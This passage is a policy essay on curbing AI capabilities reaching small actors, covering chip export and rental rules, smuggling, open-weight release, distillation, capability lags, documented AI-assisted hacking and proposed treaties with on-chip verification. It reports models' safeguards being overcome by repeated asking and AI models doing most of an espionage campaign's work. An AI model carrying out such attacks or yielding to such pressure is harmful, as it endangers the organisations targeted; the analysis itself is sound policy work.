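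Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not mention renting.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main terms:

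- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country.
- If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that report every month.

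The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre must get permission before it starts serving a restricted customer above the limit. BIS also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had thought they were legal.

The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and, very tentatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, 750 of them would need a little over five months to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and about seven years to train GPT-5. The limit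 is therefore sensibly set between the computing power needed to train a good model and that needed for a leading one. A gang that rents eight chips to run a downloaded model is far below the limit, and if the gang is in an unrestricted country, the rule would not apply to it however many chips it rented.

### Smuggling and the effect on China

AI chips are small, valuable and look like ordinary electronics, so people smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, so the scale of the trade is very uncertain. Court cases give firmer evidence of how the smuggling works. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia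 chips, some relabelled with the name of a fake company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over sales to a Southeast Asian company that had allegedly sent many of the servers on to China and kept dummies to show inspectors. A. Q. Khan's brokers used much the same methods for centrifuge parts.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not make them useless. Smugglers charge more, buyers get no technical support, and a company has trouble secretly assembling 100,000 chips in one building. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than a shortage of money.

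More recent evidence points the same way but is less solid. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's next chip will do about a twenty-fifth as much low-precision arithmetic as Nvidia's newest, according to the two companies' figures. The article appeared eight days after the rental rule took effect, so any delays must come partly from earlier enforcement or from data centres acting before the rule applied.

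The chip controls exist because of rivalry between the United States and China, which also explains much of how they have changed. That rivalry gives China a strong reason to help its companies evade the controls. But better relations would not make model weights harder to copy. The controls affect small actors mostly by slowing the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models.

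### Cheaper access and a higher frontier

Even without smuggling, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The "performance effect" is that a fixed budget buys a more capable model, so the best-funded developers also move ahead. A dangerous capability can therefore spread to thousands of people while the leading developers keep their advantage.

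Suppose training a model with some harmful capability costs $100 million today. The table shows what it would cost in later years if the cost fell threefold or tenfold each year.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |

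At the slower rate, the cost drops below $1 million after 4.2 years, and at the faster rate it reaches $1 million after two. A threefold annual fall is close to the examples that Pilz and colleagues give. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by one company's account, matching it two years later cost a tenth as much, a fall of a little over threefold a year. Neither example shows that costs for the newest models will fall at the same rate.

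Because of the performance effect, a developer that still spends $100 million after four years of threefold annual improvement gets what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The largest developers have also raised their budgets, which puts them further ahead.

Pilz and colleagues see this lead as a chance to defend, because a company that finds a dangerous capability first can warn others and use its stronger model to repair weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. The lead helps less once performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in recognising handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. It may also help little where attack is inherently easier than defence. The paper suggests that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

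### Release, theft and distillation

Costs are falling too slowly to explain how quickly capabilities have spread. A cost that falls threefold a year drops from $100 million to only about $69 million in four months. The resources needed to train a nearly current model are still scarce, but a small group can get one because a company paid for the training and then published the weights. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States have also published large models. These companies want customers, outside improvements and influence over technical standards.

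Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban some of them, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, according to AISI. The main remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked a few more times.

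Stealing a model's weights would have the same result as publishing them, unless the thief kept them private. In March 2023, somebody leaked the first Llama model within about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. The weights of a leading closed model would be harder to steal, because they are stored on guarded servers and are so large that an unusual transfer could be noticed. The most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service. A criminal group could still benefit later if the service lost control of its copy, as the National Security Agency lost control of its hacking tools.

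The third route, distillation, uses a strong model's answers to train another model. This saves the second developer much of the work of finding good training examples, though it still needs chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

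Companies can limit distillation by checking who opens accounts, looking for coordinated questioning and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning. Like a DNA supplier's customer checks, these measures are weak against a patient buyer who spreads requests over many accounts. Companies also cannot recall answers that somebody has already collected.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that scored as high. The lag is the time between the two releases. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka uses a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek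 V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports one of CAISI's results.

| Measured by | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | about 3 months |
| CAISI, via Signal and Syntax | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
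| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | about 6 months |

The figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, but Epoch's later figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's new range. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the general lag could grow to nine months if chips become harder to get and distillation becomes harder to do, but Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only three weeks earlier.

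Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, though Kimi trails well behind on general indexes. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that both CAISI and Epoch run every model in a simple standard setup instead of the software it was trained to work with. Closed developers may also have reached a given score months before they released the model, which would make the true lag longer.

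Converting a difference in ability into months adds uncertainty. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of a few months can also correspond to a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed worse than the best American models. When given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never achieved full control of the target, the most serious result, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of them on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in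 one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so this suggests a danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to a bank.

Raschka's two figures for December imply that if all Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow from about three months to about six, which is how far behind Amazon's Ergo is. American policy towards China could lengthen the lag by that much at most. Lengthening it further would require the US government to restrain American companies, which it has not tried to do. The 1990s court rulings on encryption suggest that a ban on publishing weights would face a serious constitutional challenge.

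### Documented misuse in 2025 and 2026

Most public evidence of AI misuse comes from the companies that built the misused models. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, and that Iranian groups had used it most. The hackers mostly used it for research, translation and help with code, and Google found no sign that it had given them new capabilities.

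In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to calculate how much money to demand from each. That November it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies to a Chinese state group. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decisions. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

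In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported the clearest case of a small actor doing more with AI than its own skills should have allowed. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently after money, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers had limited skill and relied on commercial AI services for planning and code. Amazon judged that the same work would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. The attackers got in through weak passwords and usually abandoned well-protected networks for easier ones.

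Two people who carried out bombings in the United States in 2025 had also consulted chatbots. Police said the soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May had used an AI chat program. Only the attacker died in each case. The cases show that attackers use AI, but it is unclear how much it helped them, because such information was available long before chatbots.

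These reports nearly all concern closed models, because only their developers can watch what users do. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with anyone. One exception came to light in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to generate commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The software reached Qwen through a public hosting service, which left traces that a private copy would not have.

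If the attributions are right, states carried out two of the four hacking operations described here and criminals carried out the other two. This split is weak evidence about misuse as a whole, because companies choose which cases to publish and look hardest for foreign governments. The known harm consists of theft, extortion and spying. No public case yet shows AI enabling a small actor to kill on a large scale, and the laboratory trials with novices described earlier suggest that, at least in biology, the models of 2025 did not provide enough help to do so.

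### Keep the capability scarce, or prepare for its spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for non-proliferation. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and say governments should know where every high-end chip is, license each sale, and require features that let a chip confirm its location or stop working if someone diverts it. They also say developers should guard the weights of dangerous models as closely as states guard weapons secrets, and build safeguards into models that the public can use. They think these measures could keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, as similar controls have done with nuclear weapons.

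The comparison with uranium enrichment holds for training new models. It fails once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model without having to train it. Chip tracking would still help against large unauthorised projects, and it would make the smuggling cases above much easier to investigate.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that falling costs put a given AI capability within reach of more people, so keeping it scarce would mean controlling ever smaller amounts of computing power. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary companies and individuals, much as in Bostrom's panopticon. Toner proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation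 buffer", during which society should strengthen its defences. In her view, controls are worth having when they lengthen this buffer without excessive drawbacks.

The cost table supports Toner in the long run, since even the slower rate of decline brings a $100 million capability within reach of a modest company in four or five years. The measured lags are a problem for her approach, because they put the buffer for open-weight models at only a few months. Many organisations hit by WannaCry in 2017 had not installed a Windows update, released about eight weeks earlier, that would have protected them. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop and approve, which was a record. Six months is enough to fix a browser but probably not to prepare a health service, so her approach needs developers to delay the release of some weights, which is a temporary and narrower form of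 non-proliferation.

People who favour open models dispute that delay makes anyone safer. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier, and adapt it to their own systems. Outside researchers can study how it works, as some of AISI's own staff do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that large institutions could use open models to hold off attackers with less computing power. He and others also warn that restrictions would leave a few companies and governments in control of a very powerful technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that concentrating AI in a few places creates single points of failure. The worry about concentrated power is strong, because an institution able to stop everyone else from publishing weights could also abuse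 its position.

The claim about defence is harder to accept as a general rule. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders had the same model and had already found the flaws, but their users were still exposed. Firefox's developers could reduce that danger by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them. In computing, openness may help defenders on balance if they can act on what they learn within days.

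Biology has no such quick repair, so the case for withholding some models is stronger there. Controls on chips would not be enough to withhold them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ calculations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A single H100 chip could do that many calculations in about three days. University laboratories can train specialised biological models of this size, so withholding them depends on what researchers, their funders and journals decide to publish.

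## Proposals for a treaty or agency to control AI

The United States has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022 without needing any other country's consent. A treaty or an international agency would give other states a say and might be harder to reverse. Most detailed proposals borrow from nuclear institutions, on the view that training a leading AI model resembles enriching uranium.

### An agency, a chip agreement and a cap on training

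*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency. Governments would first require their developers to report any training run above about 10²⁶ calculations, roughly one and a half times Epoch AI's tentative estimate of the number used to train GPT-5. The agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that companies follow them, and help its members share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear power.

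The agency would start by checking company documents. Later it could send coded challenges to chips to see whether they were being used for an undeclared run, and eventually its staff could visit the largest data centres. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957 and did not settle its standard terms for inspections until the early 1970s.

Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement to punish breaches. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant, as NPT members withhold nuclear material from states without safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not escape the penalty for long by stockpiling them. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, and a registry to track them could start with reports from six companies.

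*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop any training run above a set limit, anywhere in the world. It mentions 10²⁵ calculations as a common starting figure, which GPT-5 would exceed but DeepSeek-V3.2 would not. Data centres would check their customers' identities, chips would halt at the limit, and auditors would review usage logs and sales records. The paper compares this to income tax, which governments partly withhold from wages and then check by audit.

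| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Member states and, through them, five to ten large developers | States that make advanced chips and states that want to import them | Chipmakers, data centres and developers |
| What is counted | Training runs above a threshold | Advanced chips, from factory to disposal | Calculations in each run, chips and their users |
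| Who inspects | The agency | Auditors of the chip registry, alongside the agency | Regulators and auditors |
| What follows a breach | A finding that the state is not compliant | No more advanced chips until the state complies | The run stops, and regulators seize chips or impose fines |

### What a threshold misses

A threshold on computing power covers large training runs, but not a small group that copies a finished model. Regulators may also miss a run split among several data centres unless the companies that own them share their records.

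Better algorithms cause a slower problem. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ calculations today and that better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, as in the earlier estimate for DeepSeek, a 30-day run would need the following numbers of chips:

| Years from now | Calculations needed | H100 chips for 30 days |
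|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 15 |

A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would fail to cover this capability almost immediately. Regulators could keep lowering it, but by the eighth year they would have to find two servers in a back office. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that progress would soon make any fixed limit obsolete and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, but that would work for only a few years. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could easily spread training across many sites.

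Two less prominent parts of Belfield's plan would do more about small actors. The first is a duty to guard model weights. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee. The second would let regulators block the release of a model that fails independent safety tests. If that power covered the publication of weights, and survived a constitutional challenge in the United States, regulators could intervene before the weights were published and beyond anyone's control.

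Belfield also describes a rival design, an organisation that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting companies and data centres. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments review one another's rules against money laundering. This design is better suited to controlling small actors, because the organisation would assess whether each state polices the people on its own territory. Resolution 1540 requires states to do this for weapons of mass destruction but provides no inspectors to check. However, just as money-laundering rules depend on banks, this approach depends on companies that deal with the suspect, such as cloud providers, and someone who owns a server does not need one.

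### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) groups 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to working. Some appear in more than one group because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
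| Near term | Customer identity checks, a chip registry, software that confirms a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's calculations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

Some of these methods are fairly cheap. To check a chip's location, for example, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such a system for under $1 million over several years.

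Under a more ambitious scheme, proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, and an inspector could later rerun a few stretches to check whether each copy led to the next. Existing versions are not provably secure, and none works at the scale of a leading model. Until such a scheme works, regulators mostly have to trust the figures developers report. They can detect a large data centre from its electricity use, but they can't tell from that whether it is training AI or, say, modelling the climate.

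Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Governments can demand these controls only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, which he thinks might last until about 2032 at the pessimistic end or 2036 at the optimistic end. If work had started when he published in April 2026, the controls would have become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. These dates leave little room for delay, though they are rough and the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work.

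Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. A government could probably defeat the protection on one chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing so on thousands without leaving evidence would be much harder. This standard makes sense for states, which have to answer to inspectors, but it is less effective against a group that never agreed to inspections and doesn't mind leaving evidence.

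Controlling chips would not stop people from finding better algorithms, so some researchers want to limit AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe. Several of the methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power station since 1978, and an American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crime has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Other methods need more work, such as software that reads a company's code and reports forbidden research without revealing trade secrets.

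Scher names three groups who might break the rules: secret state projects, established companies, and rogue academics and researchers with few resources. The last group would be hard to find. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide, according to a study Scher cites, and he knows of no reliable way to detect every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so these researchers would eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

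Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on leading AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 5% would mean that a year's progress took twenty years. That would give defenders a lot more time, even if some people evaded the ban. The guess assumes that governments enforce the ban credibly, and it covers human researchers, but AI systems already do part of this work, and people can copy them and run them secretly.

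### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under international control, and failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and abandon its own programme before then. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

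*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on early Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They add that the shock of the atomic bomb had briefly made very ambitious ideas respectable, so a plan that looks hopeless in ordinary times may be taken seriously after a crisis.

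The NPT succeeded 22 years later. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT also let both rivals keep their nuclear weapons and called for nearly all other countries to go without them, whereas Baruch's plan would have required the rivals to give them up too. Rivals therefore seem to agree more easily on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves.

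By that standard, the Secure Chips Agreement looks more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT. The United States and its partners control the supply of chips, and Belfield thinks China would probably not belong to the agency that certifies compliance. He replies that existing rules already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would offer a way to get them. That is better than a ban, but China would have to let its rival's allies judge its conduct, and it might prefer to invest in making its own chips. Ansari cites a study that found very strict export controls can speed up the growth of a rival's own industry.

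Some strategists have looked for an AI equivalent of the mutual vulnerability that preceded the NPT. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that rivals could threaten to disable one another's AI projects to deter each other from seeking dominance alone. This might stabilise relations between the United States and China, but it works only against someone with a large data centre to attack, which a gang running a downloaded model on rented servers would not have.

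### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that a bomb is a narrow weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than diplomats usually work. Governments also disagree about how dangerous it is, and no event like Hiroshima has settled the argument. The critics add that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

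Belfield answers the last objection by saying that although a trained model may be intangible, training one isn't. This is a good answer for states and large developers, but not for small actors, who could steal a model instead of training one. Soviet spies stole many of the Manhattan Project's secrets, but the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to build a bomb, partly because it had to produce plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them the day they arrived.

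Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because failed plans are also instructive and bold ones widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. This is right about negotiations, which depend much more on how rival governments behave than on what they are negotiating about. It gives less reason to expect controls on materials to work as well for AI as they did for nuclear weapons.

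### What exists in December 2026

No government has proposed anything as ambitious as these plans in its current talks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. The statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention small actors.

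On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both measures could help against small actors, since a test might reveal that a model helps novices build weapons and a warning might concern stolen model weights. But Bessent described the purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings between the two countries, and neither aim necessarily involves small actors.

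President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The understanding concerns the two countries' own armed forces, and neither government has announced a way to verify it.

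The dispute over chips continued throughout. The new American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected to it. Yet *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi praised joint Chinese and American work against drugs and online fraud. The two governments can evidently cooperate against criminals while competing over technology, though they have announced no similar work on criminal uses of AI.

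Within the United States, the main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. Because these terms concern how companies are run, they would affect small actors only if the controls covered measures such as securing model weights and vetting customers.

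Sixteen AI companies also promised, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish policies on how they would handle increasingly dangerous models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could check whether a company protects its model weights. But companies can withdraw their promises. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

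In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI and have no power to inspect anyone. The panel could usefully assess how much AI helps small actors, since governments disagree about the danger. Cooperation between national testing institutes, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability, is the nearest thing to the start of an AI agency. Belfield wanted his agency to grow out of work like this, but the institutes have no right to inspect data centres abroad.

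### A common interest in keeping others out

The best argument for an AI agreement between the United States and China is that neither gains if a terrorist obtains a dangerous model. An engineered disease would spread through Shanghai as easily as through Chicago. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in 2004 because the United States, Russia and China all wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar agreement on AI could leave both governments free to develop powerful models, while each undertook to guard the weights, test models before release and report thefts. They would give up much less than under a cap on their own progress. The NPT was acceptable to the superpowers for a similar reason, since it let them keep their own arsenals.

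The common interest is clearest for biological weapons and much weaker for hacking. Governments sometimes shelter criminals who attack other countries, and may see little reason to deny them better tools. Even on biology, the agreement would require China to stop its companies from publishing certain models. The United States would have to restrain its own companies, or China would give up an advantage and get nothing in return. A narrow agreement that covered only models shown to give substantial help with biological weapons would require less of both sides. It would need tests that both sides trusted, so the plan to exchange testing methods may be the most useful part of the dialogue.

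States outside such an agreement would have good reason to object, because it could repeat the NPT's unequal terms for a technology that is useful for far more than weapons. Belfield expects complaints from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips but had no effective rules for leading AI models when he wrote. Sharing AI's benefits through an agency might help, but the nuclear-armed states have been slow to meet their NPT commitments, so other governments may want the benefits before they accept the limits.

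Strict enforcement would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled an off-switch in every advanced chip could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its weapons research, if they all came to depend on AI. Ansari notes that the IAEA cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant, and that importing states would resist giving the United States that ability over their data centres. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses the switch would reduce the risk of abuse, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Large AI companies might also use licensing rules to keep out competitors, and an oppressive government could use a chip registry to find people it wants to silence.

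How much surveillance an agreement needs depends mainly on how small an actor it tries to catch. Watching five to ten developers and their largest data centres would resemble the supervision of big banks. Scher's methods for finding secret research go much further and include intercepted communications, undercover operations, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. He says some of his 28 options may prove undesirable on closer inspection. These methods would be intrusive but limited if applied to a few thousand people at large companies, but applying them to everyone who could train a dangerous model on fifteen chips would amount to the monitoring of ordinary companies and individuals that Toner warns about.

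Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, AI research by the time any such agreement takes effect. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But a small model can run on someone's home computer, which an inspector would have to search to find out what the model is doing.
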